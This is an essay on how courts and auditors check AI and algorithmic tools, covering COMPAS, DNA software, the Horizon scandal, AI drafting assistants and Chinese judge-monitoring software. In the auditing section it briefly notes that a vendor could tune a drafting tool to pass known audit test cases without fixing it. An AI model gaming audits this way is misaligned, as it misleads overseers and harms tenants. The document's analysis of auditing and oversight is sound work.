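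California relies on local policies. Its Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, required each court to adopt a policy on generative AI before using it. Most superior courts now have one, according to the news organisation CalMatters, which obtained the documents through public records requests. The council's rule, 10.430, covers all work by court staff but only the non-adjudicative work of judges. A separate advisory standard covers the use of AI in adjudication. Each court decides how to test its tools, and the rule sets no penalty for breaking a policy. In Los Angeles and Riverside, the policies require disclosure only if AI wrote the entire document, so a judge who changes a few sentences of an AI-written ruling does not have to disclose that AI was used.

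The US federal judiciary asks less of its courts. In July 2025, a task force at its administrative office produced interim guidance that warns against handing decisions to AI and encourages courts to write their own policies. The guidance carries no penalties and leaves testing to the courts. CalMatters reports that the Senate has already investigated federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey over AI-drafted decisions with serious factual errors. If courts do not catch such errors first, they will find it hard to keep the other branches from supervising their use of AI.

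India's Supreme Court has proposed a stricter approach. In *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*, the blogger rawveg (2026) describes a 35-page consultation draft from the court's AI committee, dated 3 June 2026. The draft would forbid the use of AI to adjudicate, sentence or score any kind of risk, including for bail, and no authority could relax these bans. AI could still help with transcription, translation, scheduling and research, overseen by committees and audited on a schedule. A ban avoids some hard technical work, such as checking the calibration of risk scores, but someone must still check whether judges obey it, and a judge who uses a chatbot on their own phone leaves no record in the court's systems.

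UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, published advisory guidelines for courts and tribunals in December 2025. A judiciary could use them as criteria for its own audits, but UNESCO does not test courts' tools and cannot penalise a court that ignores the guidelines.

### What has reached the public

Sargeant's review is the best available test of whether British justice bodies publish evidence about how their AI performs. It covers 45 AI tools in or close to the UK justice system, of which seven had a published evaluation. The other 38 had no results that the public could read, although a trial of one, a housing advice chatbot, was still under way. Even among the 27 tools in live use, 22 had no public evaluation. Government bodies assessing government tools produced three of the seven published evaluations, academics produced three, and a vendor commissioned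 one.

The figure is weaker evidence against judges than it looks, because only 12 of the 45 tools are for courts and tribunals. The rest include advice chatbots and the Home Office's software for summarising asylum interviews. Courts may also have tested tools without publishing the results, and Sargeant could not count those tests. Government bodies account for 22 of the tools, so ministries have not set judges a good example. The Home Office did publish its own researchers' evaluation of its asylum tools, which reported inaccurate outputs in about 9% of cases. Internal evaluations can therefore produce unflattering results, and courts would make a more convincing case for supervising their own AI if they published some of these evaluations too.

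Sargeant found no study of what happened to a person whose case went through an AI-assisted process in the UK. No published evaluation of a deployed tool tested whether human oversight worked. This gap is especially serious for self-supervision because judicial guidance treats the judge's own checking as the main safeguard.

The review also covers public opinion. In an experiment by Tomlinson and colleagues, 1,186 people in the UK read about a tribunal that hears social security appeals. Of those who read about the ordinary process, 57.9% agreed that it ensured fairness, compared with 21.7% of those who read that AI summarised the case papers for the judge. In a second experiment, with 1,242 people, 23.3% agreed when the process was the ordinary one and 14.5% when AI summarised the hearing. Both differences were statistically significant, but the results for the ordinary process vary so much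 between the experiments that the size of the effect probably depends on how the researchers described the process or worded the question. Participants were also reacting to a written scenario, not to their own appeal. A survey of 2,246 people in Kenya found no significant difference in how legitimate people considered a decision when an AI clerk, rather than a human one, supplied the legal analysis.

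If the British results carry over to real cases, they are a problem for courts that want to supervise their own AI. The CJEU explained that judicial independence is meant partly to dispel reasonable doubts about outside influence on judges. A court that evaluates its software in private may avoid those doubts without addressing the public's doubts about the software. The experiments compared only tribunals with and without AI, so it is unknown whether an outside audit would reassure people.

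### Learned Hand in Los Angeles and Riverside

The two Californian pilots of Learned Hand, the drafting assistant also used by the Michigan Supreme Court, show how a court's supervision of its own AI can look to outsiders. The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In Riverside County, which has a $10,000 agreement with the company, court attorneys mainly use it to draft research memos for judges in civil and probate cases. The Los Angeles contract is worth about $314,000 and includes a plan to test the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. It allows the court to use the tool on motions to suppress evidence and on convicted people's requests for relief.

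When CalMatters asked how the Los Angeles court would judge whether the tool was safe enough for criminal and family cases, officials would not describe their criteria in detail. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it had not published results. Both courts refused to say whether litigants knew about tests on their cases. A Los Angeles spokesperson said the tests used motions that judges had already decided, although the contract also permits tests on live cases.

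Independence does not explain this reticence very well. If the court ran the tool on 300 closed motions to suppress evidence and found that the tool missed a binding precedent in 15 and invented a citation in three, it could publish those numbers, along with the pass mark it had set beforehand, without revealing anything about how any judge will rule on a pending motion.

A court's supervision of its own AI can evidently mean a few leaders and administrators supervising a contract. Some of this court's judges seem to have known little more than the public. The pilot began in February 2026, but some judges first heard about the contract at a presentation in March. One judge who attended told CalMatters that two senior judges described how the tool could generate tentative decisions on petitions under the Racial Justice Act, a state law that lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as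 racially biased. The company's chief executive and the court's executive officer denied any plan to do this. A spokesperson later confirmed that the contract permits it but said that no such use had begun.

The pilot also offers some support for self-supervision. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County district attorney, objected to using AI on these criminal motions because a mistake could wrongly imprison or free someone. That concern is reasonable, but his office argues one side of such motions. If he could switch the tool off, the prosecution would have the kind of influence that supporters of self-supervision fear.

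### Whether new programmes need more time

The Los Angeles court's main defence is that it has barely started. Its spokesperson said that even if the tests succeed, the court is "several months, if not years" from putting such a tool into service. Brazil's committee could make a similar argument about its register. Pilots are meant to produce evidence, so it would be odd to condemn one for lacking it at the beginning.

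Sargeant partly supports this reply. The review recommends adding a "test and learn" approach to conventional evaluation, in which a public body tests its most important assumptions early and adjusts in short cycles. This gives up some rigour for speed, but it is better than using a tool for years with no evaluation.

The same review gives a reason not to wait too long. Vendors replace their models frequently, sometimes with little notice, and a new version may be better at some tasks and worse at others. If a court spends three years on a thorough evaluation, the software it evaluated could be out of use by the time it finishes. A shortage of time is also hardly an excuse for missing criteria, because a court can publish what it intends to measure on the first day of a pilot, even if it has no results yet.

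### A supervisor inside the judiciary

A middle option is a supervisor that belongs to the judiciary but not to the court it examines. Under Recital 20 of the GDPR, such a body ensures that courts follow the rules, makes judges aware of their duties, and handles complaints. The highest Dutch administrative courts set up a data protection committee of this kind in 2018, and the complaint about the journalist's papers shows how it worked.

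After declining to act, the data protection authority sent the complaint to the committee. The committee passed it to the president of the division of the Council of State that had handed out the papers. He consulted the committee, then wrote and published a new policy on access to court files. The complaint led to a change fairly quickly, but the head of the division it concerned made the decision, and the committee could only advise him. The committee's chair, Eric Daalder, is also a member of that division.

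Brazil's committee is further from the courts it supervises, and it can order an audit rather than suggest one. But it has its own conflict of interest, because it also assesses which commercial AI products judges may use, and a bad audit result could embarrass the people who ordered the audit. An internal supervisor would be more credible if someone else approved the products and if representatives of litigants held at least some of the votes.

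A court's internal supervisor could also divide the work with a state auditor along the line that European law suggests. The state auditor might test a drafting assistant on 1,000 invented appeals and find that it omits a precedent favourable to the claimant in 80 of them. The internal supervisor could then check the judges' logs, which the auditor could not open, and might publish only the totals, such as that the same omission occurred in 60 real appeals and judges corrected it in 45. The remaining 15 claimants would need to hear about the omission, but no ministry would have learned how any particular judge works.

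### Evidence that would favour self-supervision

Courts would have a much better case if they could point to tools they had rejected. A court that set a pass mark in advance, published a failing result and withdrew the product would show that internal supervisors can say no to their own colleagues. Brazil's courts must record their reasons when they discontinue a tool that breaks the rules, so Brazil will be a good place to look for examples if its courts start using the register.

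A direct comparison would be more informative. Someone could plant 20 faults in a drafting tool, then give the tool and 500 closed cases to both a judiciary's own supervisors and a state audit team. If the judiciary's team found 16 faults and the state auditors found 10, perhaps because the auditors did not recognise a misapplied precedent, self-supervision would be the better check as well as the safer one for judicial independence. If the scores were reversed, choosing self-supervision to protect independence would mean missing six more faults in that test, and legislators would at least have a measured difference to debate.

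Researchers could also repeat the British survey experiments with two more scenarios, one in which the judiciary audits the AI and one in which a state auditor does. If the judiciary's audit restored more confidence, that would answer the complaint that courts are asking for trust they have not earned.

Researchers could test the fear behind this argument, that judges might favor government agencies if a state auditor graded their use of AI. If judges began to rule for an agency more often after the auditor started publishing scores, while judges outside the scheme did not, and the law and the mix of cases stayed the same, that would be strong evidence for keeping the auditor out.

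## The case for checks by defendants and outside researchers

A defendant who could lose years in prison because of a wrong score has a much stronger motive to find the error than state auditors or judicial committees, who lose little if they miss it. Some people would therefore rely mainly on defendants and their lawyers, along with the journalists and academics who test public software uninvited. They also tend to distrust official approval, because a certificate shows only that one examiner was satisfied on one occasion. If the tool is open to challenge, anyone who doubts it can test it, and the other side has every reason to attack a bad test.

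New York's experience with DNA software supports checks by defendants and outside researchers. The city's medical examiner built a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret mixed DNA samples. A state commission approved it in 2010, and prosecutors used it in thousands of cases. Its problems came to light only after a criminal defendant challenged the evidence and a federal judge opened the code to outsiders. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the review showed in 2017 that the program was unreliable and did not work as intended.

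### What a defendant can demand

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the score when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that he could not check the score because the developer, Northpointe, kept its formula as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have corrected any mistake in them.

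Letting defendants read their reports and correct errors is a weak check, because it can miss faults in the calculation. The code of the county bail tool from the first section wrongly gave two extra points to defendants aged 23 and 24. A 24-year-old reading the report would see the right age and find nothing to correct.

The court tried to compensate with warnings. *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the ruling, *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), lists five that a pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must carry. One is that the formula is secret, and another is that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. Judges also may not treat the score as the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, told ProPublica that a high score would still make a minimum sentence much less likely. Another weakness is that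 judges learn from the warnings that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction.

In New Jersey, prosecutors linked Corey Pickett to a revolver and a murder partly through TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures too small or too complex for ordinary methods. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of the company that makes it, testified for the prosecution, and the trial judge refused to let the defence see the source code. The appeal judges reversed that decision and gave Pickett's expert access to the code, bug reports and change logs under a protective order, which keeps the material away from competitors.

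Other defendants do not get the code automatically. They must show a "particularized need" for it. The trial judge considers whether the request has a rational basis (including any expert support), how specific it is, and how to protect the company's property.

The two outcomes differ largely because the cases were at different stages. Pickett wanted the code for a hearing on whether the science behind the software was accepted widely enough for the evidence to be used at trial. Loomis was challenging a sentence, and Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Since judges mostly see risk scores at bail hearings and sentencing, the right Pickett won does little for the people those tools score.

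Prosecutors dispute that reading code is the best way to test a program. In a later New Jersey case about STRmix, a rival DNA program, the state's lawyers argued that the number of tests on samples with known contributors showed it was reliable, and that most of the defence experts had never tried it. The judges in Pickett's case had cited coding errors that analysts found in STRmix in 2015. Its makers, STRmix (2021), responded that briefs in the case had contained incorrect information about their software.

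The prosecutors have a point, because testing shows how often a program is wrong and code review usually doesn't. But testing is poor at finding rare faults. If a bug affects one sample in 5,000, a laboratory that runs 1,000 known samples has only about an 18% chance of encountering it. Someone reading the code might spot the faulty line.

### The British presumption that computers work

A defendant in England and Wales starts from a worse position because the courts presume that a computer was working properly. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record had to show that the machine had worked properly or that any fault had not affected the record. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, wanted that requirement removed, and the Law Gazette recounts how it was repealed after the Law Commission recommended this in 1997. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated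 by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that a defendant can still rebut the presumption. Once there is evidence that the software may have malfunctioned, the burden of proof moves to the party relying on it. That evidence is hard to get because the other side usually controls the system.

The Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, sometimes showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches. More than 900 were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Anyone who saw that increase would have asked what had changed. But each court saw only one subpostmaster and one set of accounts, and the Post Office told many of the accused that nobody else was having trouble.

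It took a joint lawsuit by 555 people to prove that Horizon was faulty. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money resisting them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The claimants settled for £57.75 million in 2019, most of which went on litigation costs. Parliament quashed convictions en masse in May 2024. Horizon is evidence for relying on the people harmed, because they found the fault when officials would not, but also evidence against it, because some of them had already been to prison by then.

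The government asked for evidence on the presumption in early 2025. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, replied that the presumption should apply only to kinds of instrument that courts already recognise as generally trustworthy, because computer scientists do not presume that all software is reliable. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the Horizon convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. But if the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon worked, defence lawyers would at least have had a specific claim to attack.

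New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered the maker of a breathalyser to disclose the device's code for independent review, and the reviewers found significant errors. Those errors are a reason to hesitate over the ministry's suggestion to leave breathalyser readings out of any reform on the ground that the device merely records them.

Reform has been slow. In February 2026, the legal charity JUSTICE supported an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). Peers debated a redrafted version on 10 March, and the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) indicates that the government preferred to act through the rules of court procedure. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, complained that this left the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a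 computer error without proper access to the system that produced it. New procedures would have to settle that question whether or not the presumption survives.

*The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), made in June, changed the rules on case preparation and help for witnesses, but those changes did not deal with computer evidence. Lord Beamish said in the March debate that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the faulty system that some branches used before Horizon. The woman convicted in one of the Capture cases has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

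### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

Researchers can look for patterns that a single defendant cannot see. For *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica's reporters obtained COMPAS scores for more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, through public records and matched them with later criminal records. They followed 7,214 people for two years and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants with no new offence on record, the tool flagged 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it gave a low score to 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

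New York State published a study of COMPAS covering more than 16,000 people on probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited it as evidence that the tool predicted satisfactorily, but ProPublica pointed out that the state's researchers had not evaluated racial differences. The best argument for outside audits is probably that an official study can be competent and still omit the question that matters most to the people affected.

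Northpointe disputed the charge of bias. Of the defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white ones reoffended, so a flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups. ProPublica's own data gave those figures too. The two sides were relying on the two measures that conflicted in the first section's example, and Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, expressed that conflict as a formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

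FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, which is the figure Northpointe stressed. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the tool fails to flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool flags. ProPublica's headline finding was about the FPR.

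Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,200 people, but half of one group reoffends and only 30% of the other does.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Reoffend and flagged (65% of reoffenders) | 390 | 234 |
| Everyone flagged (60% of them reoffend) | 650 | 390 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 260 | 156 |
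| Do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 19% |

The formula gives the same results: 1 × 0.667 × 0.65 = 0.43 for the first group, and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.65 = 0.19 for the second. The gap comes entirely from the base rates.

A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but lowering the first group's rate to 19% with the same PPV would make the tool miss 72% of that group's reoffenders instead of 35%. Alternatively, the court could let a flag indicate a different likelihood of reoffending in each group, but a judge would then need to know a defendant's group to interpret the score.

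Northpointe's measure is useful to a judge who wants to know what a high score means for a particular defendant, while ProPublica's is useful to someone who wants to know which group bears more of the mistakes. But if the police arrest black residents more often for the same conduct, the measured base rate for them is too high, and an equal PPV is much less reassuring.

Outside auditors also make mistakes. The economist Matias Barenstein found in 2019 that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. This left too many reoffenders in the data and inflated the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The main finding stood because the false positive rates hardly changed, but the predictive values changed more. Barenstein could find the error because ProPublica had published its data, which allowed re-performance, where someone else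 repeats the calculation behind an audit finding.

### Denmark, Catalonia and England

ProPublica had scores and outcomes but not the formula. *Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024) examines Decision Support, a Danish tool that scores children from 1 to 10 for risk of maltreatment. Two municipalities had tried it on 208 cases. Through a freedom-of-information request, the researchers obtained the tool's formula, with its nine variables and their weights, but they did not have the data. The developers declined to share the code or the results of their evaluation.

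Hansen and colleagues needed only the published weights to calculate risk scores for invented children. A 17-year-old with no reports to the authorities scored 8, while a newborn with a report of parental drug or alcohol abuse scored 6. Being four years older raises a child's risk score about as much as one recent report. Hansen and colleagues found no research to justify this. They suspect that it arose because the authorities receive more reports about teenagers and because the training data left out children with no reports. In the pilot, the tool gave a score of 1 to a two-year-old reported for suspected neglect. The social worker had rated the risk at 9 and did not change the rating.

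They also found that the tool used some serious reports both as evidence of risk and as part of the definition of maltreatment it was meant to predict. A less convincing criticism is that the developers standardised the data before separating the test cases from the training cases. This is bad practice because it lets information leak between them, but with about 120,000 reports the averages would hardly have changed, so this step alone is unlikely to have distorted the results much.

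Without data on outcomes, the researchers could not measure how often the scores were wrong and could show only that some were very hard to defend. Further trials of the tool were on hold at the time of their study, after legal experts questioned whether testing it on real cases was lawful. The developers had meanwhile built a more complex version and declined to share its details.

Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, had less information to work with in Catalonia. Prisons there use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as violent reoffending, which informs parole decisions. For *Automating (In)Justice* (2024), Eticas interviewed prisoners and people who work with the system, and analysed public data on about 3,600 people who left Catalan prisons in 2015. It found no clear relationship between the risk factors, the prisoners' behaviour and the scores, and concluded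 that the tool might be neither fair nor reliable. That caution was justified, because Eticas could not run RisCanvi itself and the weak relationship could reflect gaps in the public data. Eticas established more firmly, through its interviews, that many prisoners did not know the tool existed.

In England and Wales, prison and probation staff use OASys, the Offender Assessment System, to estimate the risk of reoffending. Ministry of Justice researchers reported in 2015 that its predictions were more accurate for white people than for Asian, black or mixed-ethnicity people. The academics Melissa Hamilton and Pamela Ugwudike wrote in 2023 that outsiders could not get the data they needed to examine the system independently. It is unclear whether access has improved since. The ministry deserves credit for publishing an unwelcome result, but outsiders need the individual records, with names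 removed, to check whether its researchers measured the gap correctly or to try another measure of fairness.

### Models simple enough to read

The Danish audit was possible because the tool was a short equation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that nobody should use an opaque model for a serious decision if a readable one performs equally well. She does not think it is enough to add software that explains an opaque model after the fact, because the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the model, the court could use the explanation instead.

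She also argues that courts would not have to give up accuracy. On the Broward County data, a three-rule model predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. The model predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. A defendant can check those rules without an expert, whereas Loomis could not see how COMPAS weighed anything. A lawyer can also argue that a young man should not be jailed for his age and sex.

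Rudin's case is strong for risk scores, which use a few facts about a person's age and record. It is weaker for drafting assistants and transcription software, because no three-rule model can summarise a witness statement. A court that followed her strictly would often have to do without AI for those uses, which some judges might prefer.

Other critics doubt that people use a readable model well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they were overloaded with information. Unlike defence lawyers, the volunteers had no client to protect, so the result applies more to judges who use a tool than to opponents who challenge it.

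Making a tool readable also achieves nothing unless someone reads it. The Danish developers chose their equation over two other methods because it was the most transparent, but its treatment of age still reached a pilot with real families. A Dutch probation tool that was also public and simple was wrong for years.

### Cost and missing complainants

Few defendants or public defenders can pay for this kind of scrutiny in a single case. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and Perlin estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. An expert would concentrate on the important parts, but even 200 hours at $300 an hour comes to $60,000. A protective order protects the trade secret without making the review less expensive. It can also stop the expert from telling other defendants what the code contains, so the next defendant may have to pay for the same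 work.

People can't challenge software they don't know about, even if they have a strong motive to. The Danish municipalities never told parents or children in the pilot that an algorithm was scoring their case. In a system that depends on complaints, an agency can avoid scrutiny by not disclosing that it uses the software.

Defendants also have no reason to report errors in their favour. If a bail tool scores 100 people two points too high and another 100 two points too low, only the first group has reason to complain. Fixing only the errors that defendants report would lower the average score but not necessarily make the scores more accurate. The people harmed by the remaining errors might be future victims of crime, who never see the scores.

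Public defenders could overcome some of these problems by pooling their cases. An office with 5,000 bail clients a year could record each client's score and whether the client later missed court, and it would soon have enough cases to test the tool's calibration in its own county. It could also spread the cost of one code review across those clients, if the protective order allowed it. The office would still see only its own clients, and it would have little incentive to publish a finding that the scores were too low.

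## The case for using AI to audit AI

Public defenders have little reason to report scores that are too low, and outside researchers can test only what an agency releases, voluntarily or under court order. State auditors can have the legal power to see everything, but they have too few people to read every decision. Some of their supporters would therefore give them an auditing AI, meaning an AI system that examines another system or a body of decisions.

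The argument is mainly about volume. Suppose a court's drafting assistant writes 12,000 draft orders a year, and one in 200 has a serious fault. An auditor who reads 60 of them has about a 74% chance of seeing no faulty drafts. Reading all 12,000 at 20 minutes each would take one person more than two years. An auditing AI might read them all in a weekend, and at 25 cents a draft it would cost $3,000.

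Speed matters too, because a slow audit may describe software that the vendor has already replaced. Three officials at the Netherlands Court of Audit, the national audit office, make a similar argument in the ECA Journal (2026), the magazine of the EU's audit body, the European Court of Auditors. They want audit offices to connect to government systems and monitor them continuously, so that auditors can catch problems before they grow. They warn that offices could become "ceremonial" if they fail to modernise.

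Audit offices could hire more experts instead, but *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing* (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of AI graduates in the United States choose government jobs. The shortage also weakens the case for an auditing AI, since someone in the audit office has to set it up and check its work.

### An audit of a drafting tool, step by step

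Suppose the drafting assistant handles tenants' requests to postpone an eviction. It reads the file, recommends granting or refusing the request, and drafts an order for the judge to edit and sign. The auditor has only black-box access to the tool.

The auditing AI starts with the year's 12,000 drafts, the filings they were based on, and a record of which version of the tool wrote each draft. The version matters because a fault that first appears in March may have come from the March update.

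The AI then makes paired cases by copying 1,000 closed files and changing one irrelevant fact in each copy, such as the tenant's surname. Miller becomes Hernandez in the lease, the letters and the signature. If the AI leaves the old name in an email address, the copy contains a suspicious mismatch as well as a new name, which spoils the comparison. A person should choose which facts to vary, because relevance is a legal question. Having a young child might properly affect whether a tenant gets more time, so a tool that responds to it may be working correctly.

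Next, the auditing AI runs both versions of each file through the drafting tool and compares the recommendations.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same recommendation for both versions | 930 |
| Only the original tenant gets a postponement | 52 |
| Only the renamed tenant gets a postponement | 18 |

The 70 mismatches do not prove bias by themselves, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. To measure this variation, the auditing AI runs the 1,000 original files a second time, and 40 recommendations change. Random changes should go in each direction about equally often, but 52 of the 70 mismatches go against postponement and 18 go toward it. If the surname made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 such tests. The tool recommends 34 fewer postponements per 1,000 requests when the surname changes, a difference that no single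 file would have revealed.

Ordinary software can look up whether a cited case exists, but deciding whether the case supports the sentence that cites it takes some legal judgment, and the auditing AI will make mistakes. With six citations in each of 12,000 drafts, it has 72,000 to check. Suppose 720 of them (1%) misdescribe the case. If the AI catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones, it will flag about 650 faulty citations and more than 1,400 sound ones. A person who spends five minutes on each flag would need over 170 hours to review them all.

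The auditing AI has to rank the faults it finds. A misdescribed precedent that led to a refusal, in a draft the judge signed unchanged, belongs near the top, well above a wrong page number in an order in a tenant's favor. If the ranking is poor, the human auditor might run out of time before reaching the serious faults, which would waste much of the benefit of having the AI read everything.

Finally, the AI writes a report for a human auditor, with the paired files, the results and the version of the tool attached. The auditor reruns some of the pairs, reads the top-ranked drafts, asks the court for its response and decides what to publish. The AI may also offer a theory about why the surname matters. That theory could be wrong, but the 52 to 18 split doesn't depend on it.

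When the vendor releases a new version, the auditor can repeat the whole test overnight. The auditor should keep the test files secret and replace some of them each time. Otherwise, the vendor could adjust the tool to pass those 1,000 pairs without fixing it for real tenants.

### What public auditors use AI for today

Audit offices are still some way from running anything like this. Heyaca and Pallotta (2026) consulted 15 institutions for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and found in *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit* that adoption was at an early stage and few pilots had reached full-scale operation. According to Digital Watch's *OECD finds audit institutions are building AI capacity but struggling to scale*, 87% of the institutions had at least one AI tool in production, but many of the tools were small or still in testing. Auditors use them to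 spot unusual payments and contracts, extract data from documents, and predict which public bodies are likely to get into difficulty. Scattered data and a lack of in-house expertise are among the main obstacles.

A survey by EUROSAI, the association of European audit institutions, gives a lower figure. Alvar Nõuakas of Estonia's National Audit Office writes in the ECA Journal that only 20% of institutions had built AI into their audit work, while more than half had plans but had not started. Both results can be true because an office can have one tool in production without changing how it audits.

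AI already helps the ECA's auditors. They often face lists of thousands of EU-funded projects, described in several languages, and AI now sorts these into categories so that the auditors can choose better samples. Staff also used AI to check whether new European Commission proposals reflected the ECA's past recommendations. Reading all the drafts would have taken weeks, but AI made the comparison in under 48 hours, and auditors then checked the evidence themselves.

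A pilot in public procurement comes closest to an auditing AI. Auditors first assemble the relevant laws, manuals and evidence. They then write down the professional knowledge they normally take for granted, turn each audit question into an instruction for the AI, and revise the instructions until the answers are good enough. Emanuele Fossati, who leads the ECA's work on adopting AI, calls the early results impressively consistent and correct, but gives no error rate. He also admits that AI's effect on audit work is hard to measure.

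Some experimental evidence comes from the private sector. Two consultants at PwC, which sells AI services, cite a randomised trial of 100 professional auditors in which access to the firm's AI improved documentation and saved time. This supports the claim about cost more than the claim about detection, because an auditor can write better notes faster and still miss the same faults.

Confidentiality is a practical obstacle and would be a serious one for sealed court files. At least five institutions in EUROSAI's technology group run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on systems they control, so they don't have to send data to an outside company.

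### Auditing accounts and auditing AI

Almost all of this AI examines payments, contracts and documents rather than other AI systems. An auditing AI can compare an invoice with a contract using existing records, but to test a drafting tool, it has to make the tool produce new drafts. That requires permission to run the tool, realistic test cases and a legal standard for a good draft. Success with invoices is therefore only weak evidence that the eviction audit would work.

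When public bodies audit AI, they mostly rely on people. The Dutch audit office uses mixed teams with expertise in governance, data, models, privacy and IT, and since 2023 it has included algorithms in its annual financial audits. The State Comptroller of Israel (2026) describes a joint audit, published in March, in which 12 national audit institutions examined how well governments had prepared for AI. One of the ECA's directors says the ECA is still working out how to prepare its staff to audit the algorithms of the bodies it examines. Her team for data analysis, IT audits, AI and automation has ten people.

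### Software that reviews judges in China

Chinese courts already have software that reviews judicial decisions on a large scale, though it checks judges rather than AI. China Justice Observer's *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases* (2019) traces the idea to a Supreme People's Court policy that similar cases should have similar outcomes. The Diplomat (2019) described an early version, then used mainly in criminal cases, that warned a judge's superiors when a judgment differed significantly from those in similar cases.

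Fan (2024), in *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge Under Panoptic Watch"), describes software that finds earlier cases similar to the current one and uses them to model the expected result. If the judge's text departs far from the model, the software alerts the court's leaders, who can then intervene. By the end of 2021, 3,256 Chinese courts had software that suggested similar cases automatically, but that figure does not show how many of those courts had software that also sent alerts.

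The best case for such systems comes from Jia Yu, president of the Shanghai High People's Court, which runs one. Jia (2024), in *论数字法院* ("On Digital Courts"), points out that Chinese courts took in about 13 million cases in 2012 and more than 33 million in 2022, while the number of judges hardly grew. Staff reviewed finished cases at random and piecemeal, so courts often learned about bad judgments only when litigants petitioned or the public became angry. Shanghai's software has turned six years of judgments and other case documents, 4.83 million in all, into searchable data. By June 2024, the city's courts had built 1,390 models to check for particular problems and embedded more than 320 of them in the system that judges use.

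Many of these models look for plain mistakes. One finds people who have paid their debts but are still under a court order restricting their spending. Another found 923 suspicious claims in which people appeared to have forged car sale agreements to get money from the auction of Shanghai number plates. A third flags legal representatives whose clients receive suspended sentences far more often than normal. This may be a sign of corruption, and court leaders must review those cases. An overworked judge would struggle to spot any of these patterns in a single file.

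Supporters can also point to inconsistency between judges. Wu (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Limits of Sentencing Discretion"), analysed almost 50,000 criminal judgments from Beijing and found that the identity of the judge explained 5% to 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective norm, but a few departed markedly from it, some for several types of crime. Wu would concentrate on those few. The problem isn't limited to China. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports research by Andrzej Uhl and Justin Pickett in which judges chose very different sentences for identical cases.

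The software can also monitor court leaders. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, describes a platform in Jiangxi province that checks for procedural errors at 41 points in a case and records every step a leader takes to supervise it. Leaders had previously avoided leaving such records, so having them could make improper interference harder. But the platform also flags politically sensitive cases for leaders, including group disputes that might affect social stability.

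### Pressure to conform

The main objection is that the alerts push judges to decide as others have. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, reports from fieldwork that judges must justify a departure to court leaders before proceeding. One provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Fan adds that appraisals affect judges' promotions and bonuses, so judges who want to protect their careers have reason to stay near the average. The resulting uniformity in form may hide that two apparently similar cases deserved different outcomes.

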